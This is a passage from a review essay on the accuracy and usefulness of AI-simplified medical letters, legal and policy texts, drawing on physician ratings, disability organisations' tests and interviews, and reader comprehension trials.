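The gain in completeness in the cardiology study fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). If the two prompts were equally good, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 5.5% of the time, and researchers conventionally require less than 5%. Because that threshold is arbitrary and the study was small, the result is a weak reason to conclude that splitting makes no difference, and the comparison is worth repeating with more documents.

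The physicians' written comments are in some ways more useful than their scores. The physicians raised 25 concerns about harm: seven about inaccurate information, seven about insensitive wording, six about medication, three about missing information and two about the risk that patients would treat themselves. One physician objected that two blood vessels "WERE blocked, not ARE blocked". Rust and colleagues suspect that their own anonymisation contributed to this error by removing the dates of earlier diagnoses. Another comment concerned a true statement, which an annotator looking for omissions, additions and distortions would not have marked. The model had explained a patent foramen ovale, which is generally harmless, as "a small hole in your heart", and the physician feared that this would alarm the patient.

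### Human authors also leave things out

These figures don't show whether a person would have done better. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, requires its authors to write a plain-language summary of each review, so a model's summaries can be compared directly with human ones. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025) had GPT-4o write new summaries from the abstracts of 18 recent reviews. Eleven laypeople and two members of a Cochrane editorial group rated these and the 18 published summaries without knowing who had written which.

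The assessors considered 64% of GPT-4o's summaries and 36% of the human ones good enough to submit. The two editors also applied a checklist based on Cochrane's guidance for authors. They judged that GPT-4o summarised the results sufficiently 94% of the time and the human authors 61%. For the limitations of the evidence, which readers need in order to know how far to trust a result, the figures were 64% and 36%.

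The comparison favoured the model in some respects. Ágústsdóttir and colleagues based their prompt on the same guidance as the checklist, and acknowledge that the human writers may not have followed it. The two editors were co-authors of the study, although they did not know who had written the summaries. Most importantly for oversight, the checklist has no item for factual accuracy, so a summary with a wrong number could receive full marks. Early versions of the prompt led the model to invent, omit or alter content, and the researchers revised it until this stopped in their tests. The trial is good evidence that human summaries are an imperfect standard, but much weaker evidence of how many errors GPT-4o made.

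In *Patient-Friendly Simplifications of Outpatient Reports Using Large Language Models via Few-Shot Prompting*, Reimann, Haug and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what was missing. They used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that a clinic can run on its own hardware, to simplify 64 reports from a German clinic for older people at risk of falling. Two physicians also simplified 32 reports each. A geriatrician and a sports scientist then rated both versions of each report without knowing which one the model had written.

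Both raters found the physicians' versions more complete. The geriatrician saw no significant difference in correctness, while the sports scientist preferred the model's versions on that measure. The physicians' versions averaged 2,510 characters and the model's averaged 1,523, and the model's prompt had asked for concise text. Older people who served as patient representatives preferred the model's versions, but they rated how clear and appropriate the texts were, not whether anything was missing.

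In 48 cases, at least one of the two experts had rated the model's version as less complete. The researchers checked these cases for crucial omissions, meaning those with an immediate effect on treatment. They found three, or about one report in 21: a recommendation for an MRI scan and two referrals for inpatient care. Follow-up examinations and screening were also often missing, but the researchers did not count these as crucial. A patient who missed an appointment as a result might disagree. The three crucial omissions did not recur in an informal check with the newer Gemma 4, though this can't rule out new omissions in other reports.

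### Small models inside the hospital

Many hospitals are forbidden or unwilling to send patient data to an outside company, so they are interested in small models that run on their own computers. In *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026) tested six open models at the university hospital in Lausanne. Each model wrote patient-friendly versions of 14 French discharge letters from internal medicine, and two clinicians rated them. The ratings were between neutral and satisfied for diagnoses, completeness and safety, but below neutral for the treatment plan and the instructions to the patient, which are the parts that a patient acts on.

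The two clinicians agreed poorly about safety, and for some models their agreement was worse than chance. The models were also fairly old by the time the study appeared in September 2026, and their prompts contained no examples, whereas Reimann and colleagues gave Gemma four. Newer models or better prompts might improve the results, but a hospital can't assume so without checking its own letters.

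Healthcare in Europe's *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes a study of small language models, which a team at the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid published in *Scientific Reports*. Accessibility experts wrote three plain-language versions of each of 50 medical reports, and the researchers used these versions to train and evaluate the models. They tested Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Salamandra with 2 and 7 billion, RigoChat-v2 with 7 billion and Medical-mT5 with 3 billion. The larger Llama 3.2 model had the most balanced results, and RigoChat-v2 was strongest on quality and readability.

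All four model families made the same three types of error, which the researchers call oversimplification, clinical hallucination and incoherence. Oversimplification omits clinical details that patients need. Clinical hallucination invents data or distorts data from the report. Incoherence means fragmented sentences or abrupt jumps, and it is the least dangerous of the three because readers can see that something is wrong. Paloma Martínez, one of the researchers, concludes that human oversight remains essential. The finding shows which errors a hospital should expect from such models, but not how often they occur.

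### Why averages hide rare errors

In *Development and expert radiologist validation of a custom pipeline*, simplified CT reports for 100 patients with bowel cancer scored an average of 4.77 out of 5 for accuracy. The reviewers considered 97 of the reports accurate. Of the other three, one was based on a false assumption that the patient had had an operation, one wrongly described thickened tissue after surgery as a return of the cancer, and one wrongly described a thickened bladder wall as a sign that the disease was progressing. The second error would have frightened the patient, but it hardly affected the average score.

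Average ratings on a five-point scale inevitably obscure rare, dangerous errors. Suppose that 199 letters receive a 5 and one letter, which contains a lethal dose, receives a 1. The median is still 5, and the average falls only to 4.98 because the four-point difference is spread over all 200 letters. Similarly, in the cardiology study, the section-by-section versions had a slightly higher average for harmlessness, 4.4 against 4.3, but also received the lowest individual rating, a 1.

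The same problem is worse for GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in these reviews, because its scores are so high. In *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports*, three orthopaedic surgeons rated 100 reports that the model had simplified in February 2026. The median score was 5 for accuracy, completeness, understandability and freedom from misleading content. All three surgeons gave a 4 or 5 to 86–98% of the reports, depending on the category.

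The surgeons' agreement was almost perfect by one measure (Gwet's AC2, at least 0.93) and close to zero by another (Krippendorff's alpha, at most 0.05). Both figures can be right. The surgeons agreed that nearly everything was good, which raises AC2, but when one marked a report down, the others usually did not. The scores therefore support the claim that the reports were good overall, but they are of little use for finding the few that were not.

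Small samples add a second problem, which is that a study may contain no dangerous letter at all. Assume that one letter in 200 has a dangerous error and that errors occur independently of each other. The chance that a single letter is free of such errors is 199/200, or 0.995. For *n* letters, the chance that all of them are free is:

P(none) = 0.995ⁿ

If 0.5% of letters contain a dangerous error, the probability that a sample of 60 contains none is 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.74, so about three out of four studies of this size would find no dangerous error. A hospital that relied on such a study and sent out 20,000 letters a year would send about 100 dangerous ones.

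The calculation depends on the number of documents, not the number of raters. Rust and colleagues collected 60 ratings per prompt, but on only 20 documents.

| Study | Simplified documents | Chance of containing no dangerous error, at 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisinger and colleagues | 15 | 93% |
| Rust and colleagues (each prompt) | 20 | 90% |
| Reimann and colleagues | 64 | 73% |
| *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Simplifications of Shoulder MRI Reports* | 100 | 61% |

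Researchers would need to check about 600 documents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such error. If they check 60 letters and find nothing dangerous, they can rule out only error rates above roughly 5%, with 95% confidence.

The assumed rate of one in 200 isn't pessimistic. Alabed and colleagues found two radiology studies that counted clinically significant errors. Together, the two studies recorded 38 in 4,037 reports, or 0.9%. The rate for errors of any kind, from 13 studies, was 7.2%. The 0.9% figure is among the most useful in this literature because the sample was large enough to measure it, but it applies to radiology reports and to the models used in those two studies.

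The true rate for discharge letters could be higher or lower. Errors are probably more common in complicated cases, which the studies tended to avoid. Eisinger and colleagues chose three common diseases, and Rust and colleagues excluded rare ones to protect patients' privacy. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices every dangerous error in the sample, but physicians who check drafts overlook some.

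## Tests and interviews in disability organisations

Disability organisations write plain-language versions of bills, budgets and research, often for readers with intellectual disabilities. Their staff know from experience which wording confuses or offends these readers. But these organisations have published much less evidence about AI than physicians have. The main sources are one organisation's public statement, one interview study that included a review of 12 documents, and several articles by people in the field, who disagree about whether AI should write such texts at all.

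### The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's refusal

In July 2025, the Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) published *ASAN Says No Generative AI in Plain Language* and called on other organisations not to use AI for plain-language writing. ASAN reports that it tested several models and that all of them made big mistakes that changed the meaning of the text. In one example it describes, staff asked a model to lower the reading level of material about why autistic people deserve rights, and the model added sentences about some autistic people having very rare and amazing talents.

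Some autistic people have rare talents, so a reviewer who looked only for false statements might let this addition pass. But in an argument for rights, it suggests that autistic people have to earn those rights by being gifted, whereas ASAN believes they deserve rights with or without talents.

ASAN doesn't name the models it tested, print its prompts or count the errors. It mentions ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot only as examples of generative AI. Without the models and prompts, nobody can repeat the test. It shows that this kind of error occurred with models available by mid-2025, but not how often.

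Most of ASAN's other examples are hypothetical cases involving an imaginary program called BobAI. In one, BobAI rewrites a paper against sheltered workshops, which separate disabled workers from other workers, and the new version makes the workshops seem good. In another, a reader with an intellectual disability finds that parts of a research paper are missing. ASAN also claims that models write as if for children, that they cannot tell which words need a definition, and that too little plain-language text exists for them to learn from. Researchers could test all three claims, but ASAN reports no results.

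Other objections are matters of principle that tests cannot settle. ASAN wants disabled people to write and edit plain language, for fair pay, because they know from experience what makes a text accessible. For many it is their only job, and some cannot get other kinds of work. A flawless model would strengthen this objection, since it would give employers less reason to hire disabled writers. Losing these writers would also weaken oversight, because the organisation would have fewer people who can judge a model's drafts.

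ASAN accepts reading-level checkers such as Readable and Hemingway, which point out difficult words and sentences but leave the changes to the writer. Kumar and colleagues cite both as examples of accessibility tools that have begun to include generative AI. An organisation that wants to follow ASAN's advice therefore needs to restrict functions rather than products, for example by allowing software to flag a sentence but not rewrite it.

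### Twelve documents simplified by GPT-4o

In August and September 2025, Kumar and colleagues interviewed 11 practitioners at three American organisations, which they do not name. Organisation A is a state council on developmental disabilities. Organisation B translates bills and ballot measures for disabled people in more than a dozen states, and Organisation C is a national network of university centres.

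Five of the practitioners, who all simplify texts daily, then reviewed 12 documents that GPT-4o had simplified, saying what they thought as they read. Their organisations had already simplified the same documents themselves, so the reviewers could draw on that work. They raised four kinds of problem:

| Problem | Documents affected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missing definitions | 11 of 12 | 92% |
| Inaccurate content | 5 of 12 | 42% |
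| Unsuitable structure | 4 of 12 | 33% |
| Erased information | 3 of 12 | 25% |

With only 12 documents, the percentages are very imprecise. Finding five inaccurate documents out of 12 is compatible with a true rate between about 15% and 72%. The reviewers probably missed some errors too, since the sessions lasted 30 to 45 minutes per organisation, which left at most about 11 minutes per document.

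The reviewers also knew that AI had written the texts, and nobody counted the same problems in the human versions. The missing count matters because the human authors left out more than GPT-4o did in the blind test of Cochrane summaries. The table is good evidence of what practitioners object to in GPT-4o's drafts, but it doesn't show that human drafts have fewer faults.

Two researchers sorted the practitioners' comments into the four categories, with a kappa of 0.82. This is far higher than the agreement in the error-labelling studies, but the task was easier because the researchers only had to identify what the practitioners had complained about, not judge whether the texts were wrong.

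The most striking result concerns definitions. The practitioners identified 54 technical terms that needed explaining, and GPT-4o had defined none of them, even though its prompt told it to define any necessary technical term in parentheses at first use. The prompt may be partly to blame. It also told the model, in a list of constraints it had to follow, not to add information, and a definition is an addition. (The count may also be slightly unfair, because a reviewer who is thinking aloud is more likely to remark on an undefined term than on a defined one.)

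Knowing which terms need a definition is also hard. Organisation A explains "state plan", although both words are short and common. A program that looks for rare or long words would miss this term, and so might an editor who has never worked with a disability council. Kumar and colleagues conclude that choosing the terms takes experience with the community.

Some of the structural problems may also have come from the prompt, which asked for headings. Organisation B avoids headings and uses flat bullet lists because its readers benefit from a linear structure. If GPT-4o followed the prompt, it broke the organisation's rules. An office can avoid such errors by putting its conventions into the prompt, but that won't help with content errors.

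### Second-degree murder without a killing

One of those errors occurred in a legal text about second-degree murder. The original defined the crime as an "unlawful killing" by an act "imminently dangerous to another and evincing a depraved mind". In GPT-4o's version, the passage "covers serious crimes like kidnapping, robbery, and more".

The original has three parts: somebody dies, the act that killed them was immediately dangerous, and the offender showed a depraved mind, which roughly means an extreme disregard for human life. The simplified sentence omits all three and instead names two other crimes, so a reader could conclude that somebody who robs a shop without hurting anyone has committed second-degree murder. Many American laws treat a death during a robbery or kidnapping as murder, so the model may have taken the list from a nearby passage and left out the death. A practitioner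 from Organisation B objected that the two versions did not make the same points.

The words "and more" break another of Organisation B's rules. Its staff want every item in a list written out and explained, because a reader cannot tell what "and more" includes. In a law, the missing item may be the one that affects the reader.

A more faithful version might be: "Second-degree murder is when a person kills someone by doing something very dangerous, and shows that they do not care if people die." This is longer than GPT-4o's version but uses no harder words. A lawyer should still check it, since courts may interpret "depraved mind" more narrowly. A plain-language editor without the source would have no reason to question GPT-4o's version, because it is grammatical and easy to read.

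### Why one organisation gave up AI for policy text

Organisation B translates bills in six stages:

1. Staff scan the bills in each state.
2. A colleague checks which ones are relevant.
3. Staff create a document with links to the source. One practitioner also copies the original text below the simplified text, so that anyone can compare them.
4. Automated tools, Goblin Tools and Diffit, help produce a first draft.
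5. Staff use their knowledge of policy to simplify the text further.
6. Two analysts review the result, combining expertise in policy and accessibility.

The organisation had also tried using AI to translate policy text, but stopped because checking the output took more effort than the AI saved. It still uses Goblin Tools and Diffit in the fourth stage, although both rely on language models. Kumar and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it probably lies in what the organisation expects from the draft. In the six-stage process, staff read the bill and rewrite the text whatever the tools produce, so a poor draft adds little work. If the output is meant to be nearly finished, somebody has to compare every clause with the bill, which requires much the same reading and legal knowledge as writing the translation.

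Organisation B's objection is limited to this kind of work. One of its practitioners was not satisfied enough with AI's results for policy text, but still uses it to describe images on academic posters, where it provides a good structure and saves time.

Practitioners elsewhere had similar complaints, though some of the 11 use ChatGPT or similar tools daily. At Organisation A, one said that fixing the jargon amounted to doing the whole job, and that the time saved on sentence structure went into "verification and definition work". This person's first documents sometimes took five or six attempts. Another said that the disability community trusts the name on a document, so the reviewer is responsible for any AI mistake they miss. These are recollections, and nobody timed the work, so they explain why people stopped using AI but do not show how much time it adds or saves.

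The practitioners did not want software to write definitions automatically, because wrong definitions would add to the checking. They wanted it to flag terms that may need defining and let them insert their organisation's own wording. They also asked for tracked changes, so that a reviewer could see what the model had altered. Kumar and colleagues add that a tool should ask for approval before it shortens a list to "A, B, and others". Such a request would have alerted a reviewer to "and more", but not necessarily to the omission of the killing.

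### Human texts that miss the guideline levels

Kumar and colleagues also analysed 33 documents that people had simplified, using 28 automatic measures. The best known is the Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which estimates a US school grade from the length of sentences and words. The average grade fell from 14.7 in the originals to 10.2 in the plain versions, still above the third to eighth grade levels that the published guidelines aim for.

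| Source of the documents | Number | Grade level, original | Grade level, plain version | Words per sentence, plain version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation A | 8 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 21.4 |
| Organisation B | 11 | 17.4 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
| ASAN | 5 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 14.1 |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | 9 | 15.5 | 8.9 | 13.3 |

The overall averages give each organisation equal weight. If each document counts equally instead, the average grade level falls from about 15.3 to 10.5, and the conclusion is the same. Only ten of the 33 documents reached eighth grade or below, and only one reached sixth grade, the level at which ASAN says most plain language is written. None reached Organisation B's target of fifth grade.

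Yet the practitioners considered their texts successful. For example, council members had told Organisation A that its summaries were helpful. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the formulas do not measure what matters most to practitioners, such as accuracy, completeness and definitions. They attribute Organisation B's high scores to legal terms that it needed for accuracy.

That explanation is only partly convincing. Legal terms can account for long words but not for long sentences, since a writer can usually split a sentence and keep the legal term. In Organisation B's originals, 41.2% of the sentences had more than 20 words, and in its plain versions 40.6% did. Organisation A's plain versions are at university level (grade 13.3), and the council members who found them helpful include people without intellectual disabilities.

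The practitioners' approval also covers only some of the 33 documents in the overall average, at most the 19 from Organisations A and B. Organisation C took part in the interviews but supplied no documents, and the researchers collected the texts by ASAN and the Center for Democracy & Technology from public sources without interviewing their authors.

The formulas may miss what makes these texts easy to understand, or some of the texts may be harder than their writers believe. Both explanations may be partly true. Only tests with target readers could settle this, and Kumar and colleagues state that they did not measure comprehension. An office that rejected every draft above eighth grade would have rejected 23 of these 33 human-written texts, and a draft could meet that rule while describing murder as robbery.

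### The case for AI-made versions of everything

Rodgers argues the opposite of ASAN's position in *AI Can Create Plain-Language and Easy-Read Versions of Every Written Material*. Rodgers is Microsoft's director of disability policy and recommends the company's own tools, but the argument still deserves an answer.

Most court forms, school notices and discharge instructions never get a plain version, but a model can produce drafts in bulk at almost no cost. Speed matters too. In *We want to understand the world we live in*, Šveřepa and El Amrani of Inclusion Europe, which helped write the European standards for easy-to-read texts, complain that these versions often appear later than the originals. When a public consultation has a deadline, people with intellectual disabilities then have less time to respond than everyone else.

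Rodgers's more original point is that a fixed text gives everyone the same explanation, however well it is written. Someone reading a guide to benefits who doesn't know what "means-tested" means can ask a chatbot, request an example, and then ask how the rule affects a particular benefit. Rodgers compares this to having a skilled support person, except that the reader controls the pace and can ask in private.

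Research on plain language gives this idea some support. Monteleone, Smith and Weintraub report in *The Language of Inclusion* that pictures, for instance, help some readers but not others. Plain language also works best when someone helps the reader, but many readers have no helper when a letter arrives and may get an answer only from a chatbot.

Rodgers also warns that disabled people who reject AI outright will have less influence over how companies build it and will miss the chance to learn to use it safely. Kumar and colleagues partly share this concern. Self-advocates already use these tools, and the researchers think campaigning against that would be paternalistic, though they also reject uncritical adoption.

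Rodgers calls human review "nonnegotiable" and wants plain-language specialists, disability advocates and content experts to look closely at AI drafts, especially those about rights, benefits and legal matters. This conflicts with the promise of scale, because if all three must read every important text, the number of reviewers limits the number of texts, however easy drafts become to produce. Nobody can review a chatbot's instant answers before the reader sees them, and these answers are the most attractive part of the proposal.

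### An AI-made version of the argument

Rodgers's article ends with an Easy Read version that the author generated with AI. It has a glossary of five terms, so ASAN goes too far in claiming that a model cannot work out which words need definitions. But ASAN also warns that a model's definitions may be wrong, and the glossary wrongly defines SSI as "a U.S. benefit for people with low income or few resources".

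Supplemental Security Income (SSI) is only for people who are disabled, blind or at least 65 and who have both a low income and few resources. A disabled person with a low income and $10,000 in a bank account could read the definition and expect to qualify, but the authorities would normally refuse the application. The original article does not define SSI, so comparing the two texts would not expose the error, but a benefits adviser would probably notice it at once.

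The Easy Read version also overgeneralises. In the article, European law requires product instructions and documentation to be understandable. In the Easy Read version, "A law says information must be easy to read, understand, and use", which seems to cover everything from tax letters to newspapers. The Easy Read version also omits an important point from the article, Rodgers's acknowledgement that some organisations oppose any use of AI for accessible communication. The people most affected by this dispute would not learn about it from the Easy Read version. It does include the advice that they can keep asking the AI questions until they "feel sure", but a confident wrong answer can also make somebody feel sure.

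People overgeneralise too. In their plain-language summary of *Organizational Plain Language Priorities*, Kumar, Glazko and colleagues (2026) write that AI "was also not good at plain language", but they had tried only one model, released in 2024, with one prompt. Newer models may be much better at following the instruction to define terms.

A few errors in one article do not refute the case for access at scale, since a tool that gets SSI wrong can still give a useful explanation of "means-tested". Rodgers's case is strongest when readers want to understand a general idea or follow a public debate, and weakest when they will use the answer to decide whether to apply for money. Neither side has measured how often such answers mislead people. ASAN relies on a test without counts, and Rodgers relies on conversations with disabled people.

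### Checking every summary of a bill

New Disabled South, a disability rights organisation in the southern United States, runs a Plain Language Policy Dashboard that covers pending legislation in 14 states. Tracking software finds relevant bills, AI summarises them, and a member of staff checks every summary for accuracy, as co-founder Dom Kelly explains in the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *How Plain Language Empowers People With Disabilities*. After its launch in November 2023, the dashboard attracted about 3,000 active users a month, and it was still running in June 2025, according to the foundation's *Three Ways to Show Up for Disability Justice* (2025).

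The organisation can feasibly review every text because it limits the number of texts, selecting bills on six broad topics, such as accessibility, civil rights and education. The dashboard shows that such a service can run for more than a year and a half. However, Kelly does not report how long the checks took or how many summaries needed correction, so it is unclear whether the checks catch the errors. The number of users also doesn't show whether they understood the summaries.

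Šveřepa and El Amrani also expect people to keep reviewing the output. They think AI will get better at easy-to-read text and may leave fewer jobs for people with intellectual disabilities who write it, but they expect more texts to need review. El Amrani, a self-advocate, has edited such texts for more than 15 years. The two are just as critical of some human work, describing texts that carry the easy-to-read label but barely follow the rules, and others from which readers learn that a document exists but not what is in it.

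### Tone and dignity

A text can be accurate, complete and easy to read and still insult its readers. If the housing office wrote "Lucky you, more money! Now be good and write to us within 14 days", the deadline would be correct, but an adult tenant would have good reason to be angry. ASAN sees this as a form of discrimination because it treats adults who need plain language like children. Monteleone and colleagues likewise write that plain language is "not baby talk". Barrows, Dutil and colleagues, from Green Mountain Self-Advocates, write that they sometimes feel talked down to, and that wanting plain language doesn't mean a person cannot understand complicated information.

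The four kinds of problem that the practitioners found in GPT-4o's documents do not include tone. This is only weak evidence that a childish tone is rare. The prompt specified a respectful, neutral tone, and many of the documents were about policy or research, which may make a chatty tone less likely. Kumar and colleagues also describe only one of the 11 practitioners as having an intellectual or developmental disability, and people who are not the target of condescension may be slower to notice it.

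Some organisations ask target readers about tone as well as difficulty. Impact's *From the Editors* describes a committee of self-advocates at the University of Minnesota's Institute on Community Integration that reviews study questions and other materials for anything that people with intellectual disabilities might find offensive or hard to understand. At the Association of University Centers on Disabilities, staff draft the newsletter and show it to the self-advocate Weintraub, who says yes or no, or discusses the wording with them.

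These reviewers might also have caught the phrase "amazing talents", which is a problem of dignity as much as accuracy. A checklist could have them judge whether the text addresses them as adults and whether it implies that they must earn something other people simply have. CREATE, a research centre at the University of Washington, plans to publish criteria written by the readers themselves for judging simplified texts.

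## Trials with readers

Researchers can test whether people understand a simplified text by giving it to one group and the original to another, then asking both groups the same questions. Such tests are rarer than expert reviews. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review from September 2026, found 14 studies of chatbots in communication between doctors and patients, and 11 of them evaluated only the chatbots' output.

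### One discharge letter in two versions

For *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) wrote a fictional discharge letter in Italian for a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition, and had GPT-4 rewrite it. They gave readers GPT-4's version uncorrected, so the results show how an early version of the model (March 2023) performed without a human check.

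The first study analysed 341 adults recruited through social media. The second used a longer letter and analysed 791 medical and nursing students at the University of Turin. In both studies, people with an odd age received one version of the letter and people with an even age received the other. The researchers call the studies quasi-experiments because this rule, rather than chance, assigned the letters. The rule is nearly as good as chance for the general public, since there is no reason to think 40-year-olds read better than 41-year-olds. It is riskier with students, because a class of mostly 19-year-olds would mostly get the same letter. However, the two groups of students had similar characteristics, and the advantage of GPT-4's letter remained after the researchers adjusted for year of study.

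Participants answered questions about the diagnosis, treatment, investigations and follow-up, with a maximum score of 5 in the first study and 6 in the second. Among the general public, the median score was 2 with the original letter and 4 with GPT-4's version. Among the students, it was 3 with the original and 4 with GPT-4's version. People in the first study who had no healthcare background gained most, from a median of 1 to 3.5. Neither study found a significant improvement in identifying the follow-up date, presumably because both versions stated it clearly.

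About a quarter of the participants in the first study did not finish the questions. The advantage of GPT-4's letter would disappear only if every dropout who received it had scored 0 and every dropout who received the original had scored 5, which is very unlikely. A more serious weakness is that the researchers scored the open-ended answers without blinding, so they may have marked one group more generously. The samples also included few of the people who struggle most with such letters.

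The two versions scored almost the same on Gulpease, an Italian readability formula (48.6 for GPT-4's letter and 49.9 for the original in the first study). An office that chose between them by this score would have had no reason to prefer the one that people understood better.

### Confidence rises more easily than understanding

The gain was much smaller in the largest trial, which Google ran with 4,563 participants. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 1.5 Flash to simplify 31 short texts from six subject areas. They excluded people with a background in the subject. Each question had five possible answers, so guessing would get 20% right. Readers of the originals got 44.3% right, and readers of the simplified texts got 48.2%.

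Medical research papers accounted for much of the improvement, with a gain of 14.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for finance and 3.5 for law. The overall average implies that readers of the simplified texts did about two points worse in biology and literature, although chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Yet their confidence in their answers rose significantly in both subjects. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

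That matters because many trials with patients only ask how the text seemed to them. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT* (Anand, Ghersin and colleagues, 2025), 61 patients each read an original MRI report on a fistula, an abnormal channel near the anus, and GPT-4o's summary of the same report. The order was random and the researchers did not reveal which text was which, though most patients could tell. On five-point scales, patients rated the summary higher by the following amounts:

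| Rating | Simple case (31 patients) | Complex case (30 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| Comprehensibility | 1.19 | 1.60 |
| Usefulness | 0.84 | 1.43 |

Trust in the summary did not differ significantly from trust in the original report in either case. This was reasonable, since clinicians had reviewed the summaries before patients saw them, but nobody tested whether the patients knew where the fistula was. Clinicians found hallucinations in 29 of 250 summaries, typically in descriptions of the fistula's position on a clock face. Patients in the pilot study had named clock-face positions among the most helpful features, and the researchers had built them into the prompt.

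Other studies have the same limitation. The Technical University of Munich (2025) describes a trial with 200 cancer patients, half of whom received a simplified CT report. Reading times fell and satisfaction was high, but neither result shows that patients could say what the scan had found. *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification* also relied on participants' ratings. It acknowledges that the original report was written for professionals, so a large difference between the ratings of the two versions is unsurprising.

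Readers can also prefer a less precise text. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from various scientific fields preferred the simplified version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments. But some simplifications used vaguer phrases in place of technical terms such as "NP-hard", which describes a class of very difficult computing problems. Experts therefore edited the texts afterwards.

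### Where the right answers come from

Even a real test of comprehension can miss an error in the text. Suppose the simplified housing letter gives a deadline of 40 days when the source gives 14. If researchers write their questions from the simplified letter, they will mark "40 days" as correct, and every reader could get full marks and then miss the deadline.

Guidroz and colleagues avoided this by writing the questions from the original texts before seeing the simplified ones. A distortion then lowers the score, but so does a sentence that is merely hard to read. They did find questions that readers of the simplified text answered less well, and could not tell whether the cause was chance or distorted information. Looking at the wrong answers themselves would help, as the housing letter shows:

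| Simplified letter | Typical answer | Marked against the simplified letter | Marked against the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Within 14 days", in a clear sentence | 14 days | Right | Right |
| "Within 14 days", in a confusing sentence | Varies | Often wrong | Often wrong |
| "Within 40 days" | 40 days | Right | Wrong |
| No deadline | "It doesn't say" | Nobody would ask | Wrong |

A sentence is probably unclear if readers give different wrong answers about it, but if most give the same wrong answer, somebody should compare the letter with its source.

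*Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (Agrawal and Carpuat, 2023) used the idea in the last row. Readers could mark a question as unanswerable, and they did so for at least 14% of the questions when they read output from the best of the systems trained on example simplifications. Those systems are now old, but the method would work equally well with a current model.

Questions written from the source still leave most of a text untested. The Turin scores had a maximum of five or six points for letters of several hundred words, so an error in a fact that no question covered would not have lowered the score. This is a reason to ask about facts that could harm the reader if they were wrong, such as a deadline or a dose, and to have a domain expert choose them.

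### Words that readers find difficult

None of these trials focused on people with intellectual disabilities, for whom Easy Read exists. In *EASIER System. Evaluating a Spanish Lexical Simplification Proposal* (2022), Alarcon, Moreno, Martínez and a fourth colleague worked with 25 older people and 25 people with intellectual disabilities. EASIER predates ChatGPT and helps with individual words rather than rewriting whole texts. *Designing user interfaces for content simplification aimed at people with cognitive impairments* explains that it highlights difficult Spanish words and offers a synonym, a definition and a pictogram for each.

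The participants marked the words they found difficult. Moreno and Martínez report precision and recall, which measure how closely two lists of words match. For people with intellectual disabilities, precision was 0.58 and the combined score (F1) was 0.56, which implies a recall of about 0.54. Only a little more than half the words on each list therefore appeared on the other. For older people, precision was 0.54 and recall was 0.73.

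The published explanations of these numbers are hard to reconcile. Moreno and Martínez write that older people marked more words. But the original study's abstract says the texts were harder for people with intellectual disabilities, so they might be expected to mark more. The figures are consistent with the abstract if the tool was judged against the readers' marks. If so, EASIER found 73% of the words that troubled older people but only about 54% of those that troubled people with intellectual disabilities. A publisher that relied on such a tool would unknowingly leave many hard words in the text.

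The participants also judged whether the proposed synonyms were suitable. Older people rejected all the suggestions in 16.6% of cases and people with intellectual disabilities in 7.6%, while both groups accepted all of them about a quarter of the time. Moreno and Martínez suggest that people with intellectual disabilities may be more flexible. Alternatively, they may have accepted more suggestions because somebody who doesn't know a word cannot tell whether its replacement means the same thing. A reader who doesn't know "tenant", for example, might accept "owner", an easier word with a different meaning.

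Acceptance was also higher among participants with primary schooling or none (about 78–80%) than among those with secondary education (about 65%), which fits that explanation. However, the original abstract reports high acceptance among older people with a high-school education, which fits it less well.

### Choosing between two simplifications

Target readers may know best what is easy to read, so a model could learn from their choices. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025) tried this with three small open models for German in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*. Fifteen people with mild to moderate intellectual disabilities viewed pairs of simplified sentences on a tablet and chose the one they understood better in each pair. Four simplification experts did the same. The researchers then trained the models to produce sentences like the preferred ones more often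 and sentences like the rejected ones less often.

The target readers never saw the original sentence, because the researchers wanted to keep the task easy. People with a background in computational linguistics had already selected the pairs and checked that the original supported both versions. The readers' choices therefore could not serve as a check on accuracy, and the researchers did not intend them to.

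The target readers' choices were also an unreliable guide to which sentence was easier. When the same pair came up again, their agreement with their earlier choices (kappa) ranged from −0.05 to 0.30, compared with 0.38 to 0.76 for the experts. Agreement between different target readers was practically zero. They also chose the right-hand sentence 63% of the time, when random positioning should have made this close to 50%, so at least some of their choices must have depended on the screen layout.

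In some pairs, the sentences were so similar or equally suitable that the readers had trouble choosing, and comparing two sentences is more demanding than reading one. The result therefore doesn't show that people with intellectual disabilities cannot judge a text. Gao and colleagues suggest showing a single sentence and asking whether it is good or bad.

In the final test, the four most consistent target readers preferred the newly trained model's sentence between 30% and 58% of the time, depending on the reader and the model, and no model had a significant advantage. The experts significantly preferred one of the three models trained on their own choices. All the trained models scored lower on an automatic measure of how closely their output matched the meaning of human simplifications, so training a model to write what readers prefer may make it less accurate.

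Models trained on the experts' choices predicted the target readers' choices about as well as a coin toss. This suggests that an expert's preference is no substitute for asking the readers, but it doesn't necessarily mean that experts misjudge what these readers need. If readers hardly agree with their own earlier choices, nobody else can predict those choices either, and asking them which of two sentences is better may not be the right question.

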